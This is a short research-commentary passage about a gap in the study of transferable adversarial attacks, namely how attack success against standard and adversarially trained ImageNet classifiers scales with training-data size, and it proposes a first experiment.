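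Researchers usually train cross-domain generators on one full dataset. Suya and colleagues mention a study in which attacks became much weaker with less data, but the study doesn't report how little data reduced them to chance. No one appears to have measured, for any attack family, how success against an adversarially trained ImageNet classifier changes with the amount of data. The most useful first experiment would probably be to run a substitute attack on two ImageNet classifiers, one ordinary and one robust, with 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 1 million training images.
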